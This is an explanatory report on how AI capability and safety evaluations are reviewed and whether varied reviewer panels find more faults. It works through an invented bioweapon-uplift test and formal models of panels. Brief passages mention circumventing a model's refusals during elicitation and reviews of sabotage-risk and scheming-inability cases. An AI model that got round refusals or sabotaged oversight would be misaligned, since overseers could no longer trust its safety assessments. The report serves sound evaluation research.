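# Who reviews AI capability and safety evaluations, and whether diverse reviewers do it better

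## What is reviewed, who reviews it, and what diversity means here

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, together with the conclusion drawn from it. Companies that build the most capable models run such tests before release, for instance to find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and publish the results in model reports, also called system cards. In a review, people who did not produce the evaluation critically examine its design, execution, evidence and conclusions. Journals and funders organise that work in most sciences, but AI evaluation has no settled equivalent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes outside assessors who work under one-off, confidential contracts with the developer and whose findings reach the public in sparse and inconsistent form. Who the reviewers should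 be, and how much they should differ from one another, therefore remains open.

### A biology test from start to finish

Suppose a developer has trained a language model, Larch, and wants to know whether it would help someone with a biology degree and little laboratory practice produce a dangerous virus. (The model and the numbers are invented.) The developer's staff reason that such a person could find the outline of a procedure in the literature but would get stuck when an experiment failed. So they write 200 multiple-choice questions, each describing a failed virology experiment, and Larch has to pick the cause of the failure. Twelve virologists take the same test and average 62%. Larch gets 108 questions right, or 54%. The developer concludes that the model falls short of expert level and that the biological risk is low.

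Real evaluations look much like this. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's risk framework, describes tests of whether a model can design and troubleshoot biological protocols. It uses the results to judge whether the model could spread weapons to people of low, moderate or high skill. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a "Limited" rating for biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 things a developer should disclose about such a test, which are a fair guide to what a reviewer can object to.

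Reviewers may question what the test measures. One virologist might say that a high score would overstate the danger, because picking a cause from four options is far easier than diagnosing a failure at the bench. Another might say that a low score would understate it, because the questions leave out the techniques on which beginners usually fail. Both objections are about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists construct validity as an issue for its own benchmarks.

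A reviewer would also check elicitation, which is how hard the developer tried to get the model's best performance. Larch has had safety training and refused 18 of the 200 questions, and the developer counted each refusal as a wrong answer. But a model may refuse a question it can answer, and a determined user may find a way around the refusal. A reviewer would want results from a version without the safety training, and from one with search tools and several attempts per question. McCaslin and colleagues cite work in which single techniques of this sort raised a model's scores enough to rival much larger models. They also mention two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests in which the version with safeguards scored higher, so it is worth testing both versions.

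Scoring faults can be as mundane as a formatting error. On three of the biology tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the testing software gave models an answer format with a dollar sign before the placeholder for the chosen letters. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the scoring program treated their clear answers as missing. If the same thing happened to 14 of Larch's answers and ten of them were right, correcting the fault would raise its score to 118 out of 200, or 59%. If a version of Larch without safety training then answered the 18 refused questions and got 12 right, the score would rise to 130, or 65%. These two corrections, neither of which requires any knowledge of virology, would move Larch from eight points below the experts to three points above them. But only someone who knows the experiments will see mistakes in the answer key.

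The statistics would have been a problem even if the 54% had stood. With 200 questions the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 200), about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 61%. If the virologists' individual scores have a standard deviation of ten points, the interval for the average of twelve people runs from about 56% to 68%. Treat the two samples as independent and the eight-point gap could be anything from minus one to seventeen. The data do not exclude that Larch equals the experts. (Larch and the virologists answered the same questions, so a comparison question by question would be sharper. The developer has not published one.)

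The last step, from score to risk, is probably the weakest. The developer was worried about beginners but compared the model with experts. A model can be worse than a virologist and still help a beginner a great deal, so the useful comparison is between what beginners can do alone and what they can do with Larch. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would have overturned the conclusion, and whether they set that threshold before they saw the score. They also warn about using other models as the standard, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* does when it compares Beam with twelve open models, because as those models improve, a model can be "no worse than the rest" and still be dangerously skilled.

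### Work that resembles review

The literature often does not distinguish reviewing an evaluation from several related jobs. Brundage and colleagues, for example, use "assessment" for both measuring a system and confirming a claim about it.

A body that runs its own evaluation is acting as an evaluator, not a reviewer. When a government institute gets early access to Larch and gives it a different biology test, the institute produces new evidence, which may be more useful than any critique, but it has not yet examined the developer's 200 questions. One body may do both. Brundage and colleagues give two real cases that are closer to review. OpenAI asked outside parties to criticise its risk assessment of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released publicly, and showed them earlier drafts. Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to comment on a report about the risk of sabotage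 by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, and METR examined the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards.

Raters have the narrower job of judging single outputs, for example whether one answer from Larch is harmful or whether a free-text protocol deserves a point. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates annotators, who label the test data beforehand, from evaluators, who judge what the system produces. (An "evaluator" in that paper is a rater, not the body that runs the test.) People in either role can do their work without error even when the test supports no conclusion about risk.

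Many developers have published a safety framework, a document in which they promise to test for certain dangers and to act on the results. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, define compliance review as an independent check on whether a company keeps to its own framework. They distinguish it from adequacy review, which concerns whether the framework and its application are good enough to control the risk. Larch's developer could fully pass a compliance review with the dollar signs still in place, because it ran the biology test when it said it would and took the action that its framework attaches to a low rating. Checks on reporting have much the same limit. McCaslin and colleagues say that a model report can satisfy their own standard even if the evaluation behind it is badly flawed, provided that readers get enough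 information to notice.

### Parties, independence and the bodies that review

Reviewers are usually sorted by their relation to the developer. The first party is the developer itself, the second party is a contractor working for the developer, and a third party is independent of the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places the three along a spectrum of independence.

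Papers use the terms "second party" and "third party" inconsistently. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes a second-party audit as one done by a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency that buys an AI system, or by someone the counterparty hires. It notes that some people call a paid consultant a "third party". *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves "third party" for organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer. Many "third-party evaluators" would not meet that definition, because developers usually grant access to unpublished material by contract.

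It seems better to ask directly about independence, meaning the freedom to choose methods, interpret results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. Independence comes in degrees, and a contractor with a firm right to publish might have more than an academic who depends on the developer for free computing time. Brundage and colleagues write that, as of January 2026, evaluators "depend on company goodwill".

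Internal teams know the most. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, found internal evaluation more mature and robust than independent evaluation, with better access to relevant material, but added that companies may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be. An internal team can carry out a review in the sense used here if its members had no part in the test. Contractors come next. For compliance reviews, Homewood and colleagues consider large accounting firms, consultancies, law firms, security auditors and AI evaluation firms, alone or in combination. Their most modest option is an accounting firm by itself, which may be enough for checking records against promises but would have little to contribute on whether the virology questions were well chosen.

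There are few specialist evaluators. Brundage and colleagues name METR and Apollo Research, both non-profits, along with SecureBio, Irregular and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nine national governments, including those of Kenya and Japan, and the European Union now work together on evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

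Academics and civil society groups often work without any invitation. *Outsider Oversight* credits non-profits, journalists and academics with critical roles in exposing weaknesses in AI systems, although their work is not conventionally counted as auditing, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* treats audits by researchers and civil society as vital. Affected people are the hardest group to place. They are the applicants in the case of a hiring tool, and nearly everyone in the case of Larch, since they include anyone who would have to live through an outbreak. NTIA wants auditors to check whether the developer adequately sought the views of workers, consumers and communities. Giving those views is participation, meaning a contribution to an evaluation or its review. Authority is the power to decide what to test, how to run the test and what to publish, and a developer can offer extensive participation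 without giving up any authority.

### Four kinds of difference

Calls for diversity in this field seldom specify the kind. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), a workshop account, justifies outside evaluation partly by its "diverse perspectives and expertise". At the workshop, the head of Microsoft's AI red team, which deliberately tries to make systems fail, said that diverse teams make for diverse testing, and that hers draws on other Microsoft teams and on outside experts in particular harms. Diversity here mostly means differences in training and employer, though a reader could easily take it to mean something else.

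*Disciplinary* diversity is difference in training and method. Unlike a statistician, a virologist with years of lab experience may see that the answer marked correct for one of Larch's questions comes from a textbook and would not fix the experiment.

*Institutional* diversity is difference in employer, funder and incentives. Colleagues at the same company may have counted refusals as wrong answers for so many years that they no longer notice they are doing it. A reviewer from a government institute that has seen several developers' tests would ask why this test did not also use a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

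*Geographic and linguistic* diversity concerns where reviewers live and work and which languages they use. For example, if everyone who checked Larch's refusals did so in English, a Korean-speaking reviewer might find that Larch answers the same questions in Korean.

*Demographic* diversity covers characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity and disability. It probably matters little for the biology test, since a reviewer's age has no obvious bearing on how they check a confidence interval. It matters more in a test of whether a chatbot produces abuse, because a member of the targeted group may recognise a coded insult that counts as harmless under the scoring guide.

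A panel can be mixed in one respect and uniform in others. McCaslin and colleagues took comments on their standard from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies, but chose them for experience in transparency standards, the design of chemical and biological tests, or misuse research. Whether more variety would have helped depends on how correlated the experts' errors were, meaning how much they would make the same mistakes because they share training, data or incentives. The results of formal models of panels also depend on this correlation.

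### Three reasons for wider participation

People who want more and different reviewers argue that these reviewers will find more errors, that conflicts of interest will bias the verdict less, and that the result will have more legitimacy. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, makes milder versions of all three claims in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), where it says that outside assessment may supplement expertise, add methodological independence and build confidence in safety claims. These are separate factual claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

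On errors, Brundage and colleagues report that testing by AISI and CAISI before release found safety problems that developers then fixed. This evidence comes from AI evaluation itself and shows that outside reviewers find problems, but it doesn't show that differences among reviewers were the cause, because any additional reviewer will find something given time. Crediting diversity would require comparing mixed and uniform panels of equal size and skill that spent the same number of hours on the same evaluation, and counting false alarms as well as real faults.

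Measuring bias requires comparing how reviewers with a stake in the outcome and reviewers without one judge the same evidence. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, complained at the Stanford HAI workshop that companies write their own tests and then grade themselves. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also warn of groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to keep doubts quiet, but the research behind that comes from organisational psychology. These are good grounds to expect bias in reviews of AI evaluations, but they don't measure how large it is.

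Legitimacy depends partly on what people accept, which surveys can measure. Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans favoured independent expert evaluation of AI over companies' self-assessment, and even over direct government testing. Yet the public can trust a review that is wrong. Legitimacy also involves a moral claim that those who would bear the harm should have a say in judging the risk, which counting detected errors cannot settle.

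The same review can have one of the three and lack another. A small group of virologists and statisticians paid by the developer might well find every fault in the Larch test, but few outsiders would believe them. A panel of citizens could be widely trusted even if it never opened the scoring logs.

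## Theoretical arguments for and against mixed review panels

The following models and arguments come from statistics, economics and philosophy, and none was devised for reviews of AI evaluations. They are useful mainly because they show what would have to be true for a mixed panel to do better than a uniform one.

### Finding faults

Suppose two people review the Larch test, and its faults lie either in virology or in statistics. Each reviewer finds a fault in their own field with probability 0.6 and a fault in the other field with probability 0.1, and they work independently. Two virologists both miss a virology fault with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they find 84% of such faults. They both miss a statistical fault with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they find 19% of those. A virologist and a statistician both miss a fault in either field with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so they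 find 64% of all faults.

Replacing the second virologist with a statistician therefore lowers the chance of finding a virology fault by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of finding a statistics fault by 45. If p is the share of faults that lie in virology, the two virologists find more faults on average when 0.84p + 0.19(1 − p) > 0.64, that is, when p is above about 69%. If seven out of ten faults are in virology, the two virologists would find 6.45 on average and the mixed pair 6.4. If only six are in virology, the virologists would find 5.8 and the mixed pair still 6.4.

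Whoever appoints the reviewers doesn't know p in advance, which favours the mixed pair. The mixed pair finds 64% of the faults wherever they are, while the virologists could find as few as 19%.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. Two virologists who trained on the same techniques may well overlook the same things. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5 in both fields, they find only 72% of virology faults and 14.5% of statistical faults, and they beat the mixed pair only when more than 86% of the faults are in virology. If their misses are instead independent, but the only available statistician finds just 30% of statistical faults, the mixed pair finds 37% of those faults, and two virologists do better when more than 47% of all faults are in virology. The model leaves out false alarms, which are probably more common when people comment outside their own field.

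### Averaging estimates

Some questions in a review call for a number, such as the percentage of beginners who would complete a procedure with Larch's help. If the panel averages its members' estimates, an identity holds for any set of numbers:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

People often cite the "diversity prediction theorem" in favour of mixed groups. Under this theorem, the squared error of a group's mean estimate equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, derives it from Pythagoras's theorem. If the true figure is 40 and three reviewers estimate 30, 45 and 60, their squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. The variance of the estimates around their mean of 45 is 150, and the squared error of that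 mean is 25, which equals 175 − 150. Because a variance cannot be negative, the squared error of the panel's mean is never larger than its members' average squared error.

Despite the minus sign, maximising variance does not necessarily reduce the panel's error, because a more extreme estimate usually raises both terms on the right. If the reviewer who said 60 had said 90, the variance would have risen from 150 to 650, but the squared error of the mean would also have risen, from 25 to 225. A panel that estimated 44, 45 and 46 would have the same mean as the original panel and the same squared error of 25, with almost no variance. Romaniega criticises a lecture in which Scott Page, an economist and the best-known advocate of these results, attributed crowds' large mistakes to a lack of diversity. A large collective error implies a large average error, but the estimates can still be far apart.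 Romaniega adds that Page makes the point correctly in a later book, where he advises against simply picking the most diverse group.

What helps is for errors to point in different directions, and this depends on their correlation. If n reviewers have errors of equal variance and each pair of errors has correlation r, their average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reviewers. Six reviewers with r = 0.5 count as 6/3.5, or about 1.7. Doubling the panel to twelve only raises this to 1.85, and no number of additional reviewers takes it past two. Six reviewers with r = 0.2 count as three, and they could be noticeably worse individually, with an error variance up to 75% higher, before their panel lost its lead over the first one.

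There is a good case for choosing reviewers whose errors are weakly correlated, but changing a panel's members may not lower the correlation. If all the reviewers rely on the same system card and the developer has left something out of it, the omission will mislead a virologist and a statistician alike. Giving the panel access to the raw logs might then help more than adding a new member.

### The Hong and Page theorem

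Reviewers also build on one another's work, which averaging doesn't capture. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the benefits of diversity in problem solving to this kind of combination rather than to spreading risk, as in a portfolio of shares. In the Larch test, recovering the answers that the scoring program had lost and dealing with the refusals would together lift the model above the virologists' average, but neither correction would do so alone.

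Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, made the most influential formal argument of this type. They imagine a pool of people who look for the best of many possible solutions, and they assume the following:

- Everyone in the pool values the solutions in the same way, and exactly one solution is best.
- Wherever a person starts, they end up with a solution at least as good, and trying again from there gets them no further.
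- The problem is difficult, in that nobody reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- The pool is diverse, in that for every solution other than the best, at least one person can move on from it.
- One person has the highest average performance.
- A group gets stuck only at a solution where every member would get stuck.

The theorem concerns people drawn from the pool at random, where the same person can be drawn repeatedly. With probability one, there are group sizes N₁ and N, with N larger, such that N₁ people drawn at random outperform the best N₁ of N people drawn at random. The proof first shows that a large enough random group contains everyone needed to get from any starting point to the best solution. It then shows that when N is large enough, the best N₁ are all copies of the single best person, who by assumption sometimes fails to reach that solution.

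A small example from Romaniega, recast here as reviewers improving an evaluation report, shows how this works. The report has four possible versions, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Ann can turn version one into version two and version three into version four, but she cannot improve version two. Ben can only turn version two into version three. Starting from a version picked at random, Ann scores 0.75 on average and Ben about 0.69. Ten copies of Ann still average 0.75, because none of them can improve version two. Ann and Ben together always reach version four.

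Hong and Page also ran a simulation without copies. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value up to 100. Each simulated problem solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12 and moved ahead by one of these whenever doing so led to a higher value. Solvers in a group took turns until none could reach a higher value. Ten solvers chosen at random reached 94.5 on average, against 92.6 for the ten best individuals. With step lengths of up to 20, the gap widened to 96.1 against 93.5. However, the solvers were close in ability. In one typical run the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so solvers chosen at random were individually only slightly weaker than the best.

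### Thompson's objection and the replies

In 2014 the mathematician Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*. She gave a counterexample in which two solutions have equal value and people can move back and forth between them without ever reaching the best solution. The theorem as published was therefore false, although it holds if no two solutions have the same value. She then argued that the corrected theorem is trivial, because everyone in the pool working together always succeeds, while the best person alone sometimes fails and copies of that person add nothing.

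In Thompson's illustration, both groups are made up of copies of six problem solvers. One group is fifty copies drawn at random, and the other is the best fifty from 10,000 drawn the same way. The copies matter for any practical use because neither employers nor people who appoint review panels choose members like this.

She argued that the random groups in the simulation did well because they were random, since randomised algorithms often beat deterministic ones. When she put together groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She also pointed out that if the measure were relabelled "hostility", the same results would equally justify concluding that hostile teams are best.

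Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though he saw considerable value in her discussion of randomisation. He proposed handling the counterexample with a rule for breaking ties. Romaniega replies that such a rule only chooses between the two equal solutions, and the group still doesn't reach the best one. The theorem can be repaired by assuming that, for every solution short of the best, somebody can strictly improve it, but this comes very close to assuming the conclusion.

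The reply on randomness is stronger. Hong and Page's measure compares step lengths position by position, so it gives maximum diversity to two solvers who use the same three steps in a different order. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues instead put together groups whose step lengths covered as much of the available range as possible. These groups, chosen without randomness, clearly beat the random ones. Singer defends the same idea of coverage in *Diversity, not randomness, trumps ability* (2019). So Thompson seems to be right about the theorem but wrong about why the random groups won in the simulation.

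Grim and colleagues nevertheless reject the popular conclusion that diverse groups beat experts. In the original simulation the values are completely random, so whoever does best on one problem is merely lucky and no more likely than anyone else to do well on the next. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points similar in value, the same solvers began to do well on one problem after another, as one would expect of experts. Once neighbouring values were similar enough, groups of the best performers overtook the random groups, though only by a little (0.760 against 0.756 in one setting). Allowing a wider range of step lengths put the random groups ahead again. Smaller groups favoured the best performers, which matters because review panels are usually small.

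Romaniega goes further and proves a theorem in which ability beats diversity. In his version, one member of the diverse group makes a single solution worse, another changes it back, and the group stops there in disagreement. But he assumes that nobody in the able group makes such a mistake, so his result depends on its premises as much as Hong and Page's does. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

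### Which premises a review panel meets

A panel that reviews AI evaluations easily meets the difficulty premise, because no single reviewer can find everything wrong with a test like Larch's. The other premises are harder to meet.

The assumption that reviewers share a standard of value is plausible for a lost answer, which everyone would want to restore, but much less plausible for deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable. Romaniega raises the same objection to applying the theorem to democracy, where people disagree about values as well as means.

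Reviewers may also make an evaluation worse. A confident statistician might persuade the panel to drop twenty questions as outliers when a virologist would know that they are the most informative ones. The premise that reviewers never make things worse requires everyone to recognise an improvement, even outside their own field. This is realistic for arithmetic but less so for laboratory skill, which is hard to put into words. There may also be faults that nobody in the pool can find, especially with a new kind of model, and then the diversity premise fails too.

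The best reviewers also may not be alike. In the theorem they are identical, and in the simulation they are similar because one kind of problem determines who ranks highest. A panel organiser who ranked candidates by a virology exam would get very similar reviewers, but one who looked for the best virologist and the best statistician would get both ability and difference without relying on the theorem.

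Finally, reviewers often have to give a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether the evidence supports a "low risk" conclusion. The theorem cannot apply to this case. If there are only two answers and nobody always reaches the right one, everybody must get stuck at the wrong one, but the diversity premise requires somebody to be able to leave it. *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, by Duijf, credits the general result to John Weymark and offers a different model for such verdicts.

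In Duijf's simulations, each person forms an opinion by consulting five sources out of 13 or 17, each with its own fixed probability of being right. Panels have nine members. The expert panels, made up of the nine best individuals, did at most 1.7 percentage points better than their best member because their members consulted many of the same sources and seldom disagreed. Under majority voting, mixed panels did better when the sources were right 70% or 75% of the time on average, and expert panels did better at 65% and below. Pooling all the evidence before the vote changed the winner in only one of the ten settings, although Duijf had expected it to help mixed panels.

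This suggests that variety is most useful when most of the available evidence is good. If some sources are no better than chance, a panel that consults all of them takes in a lot of unreliable evidence. AI evaluation may have this problem, because many of its methods are new and nobody knows how often they mislead. However, Duijf gave every simulated member the same number of sources and told the panel nothing about which ones were reliable. On a real panel, a statistician can tell the others to ignore an average with no confidence interval.

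### From demographic difference to different reasoning

All these models concern differences in what people know or how they work. Hong and Page call this functional diversity and distinguish it from identity diversity, which covers demographic characteristics, culture, ethnicity and training. They find it plausible that race, gender or age influences how people see a problem, but their model doesn't establish this. They also cite research in which identity-diverse groups had more conflict, worse communication and less trust.

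The theorem therefore supports a demographically mixed panel only with two more premises. The first is that demographic differences bring differences in reasoning or knowledge, and the second is that those differences matter for the evaluation under review. The second looks doubtful for the Larch questions, even if the first is true. Both are more plausible for a test of whether a chatbot produces abuse, and studies of raters have measured how much judgements of harm vary with background.

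Even where groups differ on average, an individual may not fit the pattern. An organiser looking for a reviewer who knows a particular slang might choose a twenty-year-old over a sixty-year-old when only the sixty-year-old knows it. It is better to ask candidates about the relevant knowledge directly when possible. Demographic categories are more useful when nobody can say beforehand what knowledge is missing, because the organiser then doesn't know what to ask. In that case, recruiting people from a range of backgrounds is a reasonable hedge.

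### Longino and standpoint theory

The philosopher of science Helen Longino makes a case for diverse reviewers that doesn't depend on a theorem. Data support a conclusion only together with background assumptions. For example, counting Larch's refusals as wrong answers makes sense only if a refusal shows that the model doesn't know the answer. People who all share such an assumption rarely notice it, so Longino thinks a community achieves objectivity through criticism from different points of view.

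In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), Helen Longino sets four conditions for effective criticism. There must be recognised venues for it. The community must take it up, changing its beliefs in response over time. Critics and those they criticise must share some public standards. And intellectual authority must be equal enough that arguments prevail on their merits, regardless of who has more power. In the later book she calls this equality "tempered" because people differ in competence.

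Three of these conditions concern how a community treats its critics, and a panel could be very diverse without meeting them. Reviews of AI evaluations have few recognised venues because so many take place under confidential contracts. Reporting standards such as the one by McCaslin and colleagues provide some common ground. But a reviewer who relies on the developer's goodwill for access hardly has equal authority, whatever their background.

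One objection is that Longino's conditions seem to oblige a community to hear everyone, including people who profit from delay and keep raising the same refuted doubt. Longino can answer that critics must respond to criticism too. That works over decades in an open science, but a panel with three weeks before a product launch needs some way to close the discussion. Her account is also a better guide to how a panel should argue than to whom it should include, because it doesn't specify how many points of view are enough.

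Standpoint theorists such as Sandra Harding and Nancy Hartsock argue that social position affects what people learn, and that those with less power sometimes understand an institution better than those who run it. For example, applicants who keep being rejected by a hiring tool may have worked out that it penalises gaps in employment, while the company's engineers have never had reason to check. In most versions of the theory, people gain this understanding by reflecting on their position and discussing it with others who share it, so belonging to a group is not enough.

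Critics object that the members of a group don't all have the same experience, and that if every perspective is partial, it is unclear why one should count for more. Both objections are serious problems for the claim that a group always knows better. They matter much less for the more modest claim that certain people are likely to know certain things, which can be checked case by case. In the Larch example, the technicians who train beginners might be best placed to say where beginners get stuck, and a panel of professors could easily forget to ask.

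### Legitimacy

Many people think that those who would bear the harm should have a say even if their input doesn't make the review more accurate. Part of the argument is that a review includes decisions that expertise can't settle. For instance, the developer's data didn't establish whether Larch performs as well as the virologists. Whether to call the model safe on that evidence depends on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to hold back a harmless one. A virologist can describe the consequences of an outbreak but has no special right to decide how much risk of an outbreak other people should bear.

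This argument doesn't need the Hong and Page theorem, and is stronger without it. If the only reason to include affected people is that they make a panel more accurate, evidence that they don't would remove that reason. Bagg's *The Power of the Multitude* describes a similar dispute about democracy. Critics cite evidence that ordinary citizens lack political competence, while defenders rely largely on analogies and formal results. Hélène Landemore's case for democracy, which draws on the theorem, is a prominent example of such a defense.

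Affected people's claim to take part has limits. If an additional member causes the panel to miss more faults, they suffer too, and they might prefer a competent panel to one that includes their representative. It is also unclear who could represent them. A model that might help cause an outbreak affects nearly everyone, and two citizens picked by the developer have no mandate from the rest. Drawing members by lot would keep the developer from choosing them, but they would still have no mandate.

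If citizens are invited only to comment on a finished evaluation, they have no authority over it, and the invitation may mainly benefit the developer, who can then say that it consulted the public. Of the decisions involved, citizens have the best claim to the one about how much risk to accept, which comes before the test. They could make it without reading the 200 virology questions, some of which would be unsafe to publish anyway, and leave the search for faults to people who know the experiments and the statistics.

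## Experiments and natural experiments with scientific reviewers

An October 2026 search of recent preprints found no controlled trial in which differently composed panels reviewed the same AI evaluation. Published accounts usually describe a single panel, with no other panel to compare it with. For example, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by one team of six.

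The closest substitute is peer review of scientific papers. Journal and conference reviewers examine the design, execution and conclusions of other people's work, as a reviewer of the Larch test would. Editors usually send each paper to at least two reviewers, so researchers can compare panels, and a large conference handles thousands of papers at once. But none of the experiments below involved a test for dangerous capabilities, and most come from medicine.

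### How many errors reviewers find

Some researchers insert errors into papers so that they can measure what share reviewers miss. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, recruited about 600 *BMJ* reviewers. The *BMJ* is a general medical journal. The researchers took three published papers on randomised trials of ways to organise clinical work, disguised them, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. One group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-taught package covering the same material, and a control group got no training. Reviewers received one paper before the training, another two to three months after it, and the last about six months later.

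*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) found that, before any training, reviewers caught an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in one paper, or 29%. The averages for the other two papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns people to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend rejection. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

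The reviewers were better at judging the papers than at finding their errors. All three papers deserved rejection, and 76% of the control group rejected the second one, though they found only 2.13 of its major errors on average. A correct verdict may be enough for a journal, but it would be less useful to Larch's developer, who needs to know about the refusals and lost answers to correct the score. The 29% may also understate what reviewers can do, since some probably stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper.

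More reviewers would find more errors, but how many more depends on whether some errors are much harder to notice than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing each of three easy errors and a 13% chance of noticing each of six hard ones. (The split is invented, but it matches the observed average of 2.58 errors found per reviewer.) Three reviewers working independently would then find 54% of the errors, including nearly all the easy ones but only a third of the hard ones. If all nine errors were equally hard to notice, three reviewers would find 64%. As in the earlier model with the virologists and the statistician, adding someone who finds different errors easy to notice may help more than adding another similar reviewer.

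Training helped slightly, and the benefit did not last. On the second paper, the self-taught group found 3.14 major errors on average and the workshop group 2.96, each about one more than the control group. By the third paper, the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for how well reviewers had done at the start. The self-taught group's reviews of that paper scored 0.29 higher than the control group's on a five-point quality scale, but Schroter and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference under 0.4 would not matter to an editor. About four in five of the trained reviewers had expected to improve.

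Other trials of reviewer training have been no more encouraging. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although results varied a lot between trials and many reviewers dropped out. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* describes earlier workshops that participants liked but that did not improve their reviews. Much longer training might still help, but a one-day briefing on how to read an AI evaluation probably wouldn't make up for a panel's missing expertise.

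### Adding a statistician

Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tested the effect of adding a statistical reviewer in a randomised trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. The journal sent every paper to two clinical reviewers, and about half the papers also went to a statistical reviewer. Separately, for about half the papers, the journal suggested that the clinical reviewers use a reporting checklist. Two raters who did not know which papers had received which treatment scored 115 papers before and after review, on a scale from 36 to 180.

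The two groups of papers without a statistical reviewer gained an average of 4.5 and 4.7 points between submission and final version, while the two groups with one gained 9.1 and 11.3. Cobo and colleagues estimated that a statistical reviewer added 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). That roughly doubled the benefit of review, but the papers' initial scores varied so much that 5.5 points is less than a third of a standard deviation. The checklist added 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Since the journal only suggested the checklist and never asked whether anyone had used it, this is weak evidence against requiring one.

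This is the nearest thing to a randomised test of disciplinary diversity, but papers with a statistician had three reviewers and the others had two, so part of the gain may have come from having another reader. The statistician's expertise seems to have mattered, because the largest gains included quantitative methods (0.50 on a five-point scale) and study design (0.41). However, organisation and writing style also improved, and any careful third reader might have helped with those. A control group with a third clinical reviewer would have separated the effect of expertise from the effect of an extra reader.

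The label "statistician" is also a bit misleading. Of the 39 statistical reviewers, 16 had degrees in statistics and 13 had degrees in medicine, but all had experience with research methods. For the Larch test, a biologist who has spent years analysing data might be as good a statistical reviewer as a statistician.

The trial measured how well papers reported their research, not whether the research was sound, and a clearly reported study can still have a bad design. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined two trials of added statistical reviewers, with 105 manuscripts, and found an improvement of 0.58 standard deviations, so the result doesn't rest on one journal issue or one group of reviewers.

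### Choosing reviewers by their credentials

A panel that needs a statistician and a virologist still has to choose among candidates in each field, and training and experience are the obvious criteria. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, tested whether these predict review quality at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where editors rate the quality of every review from 1 to 5. They asked 306 reviewers about their backgrounds and compared the answers with the ratings of 2,856 reviews.

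Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and experience of leading a funded project did not predict good reviews. A degree in statistics or epidemiology was at most a weak predictor, and the trend was not statistically significant. After adjustment for the other factors, reviewers at university-run hospitals had 85% higher odds of writing an acceptable review than those at other teaching hospitals. People who had assessed grant applications were also more likely to write an acceptable review, while members of research ethics boards were less likely to. Reviewers less than ten years out of training did better in unadjusted comparisons.

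Even combined, this information had almost no practical use. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, the statistical model would pick out the better one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is partly because the journal had already stopped using people who regularly wrote poor reviews, and only 189 of the 2,856 reviews were unsatisfactory. Credentials might distinguish good reviewers from bad ones better in a pool that nobody has screened.

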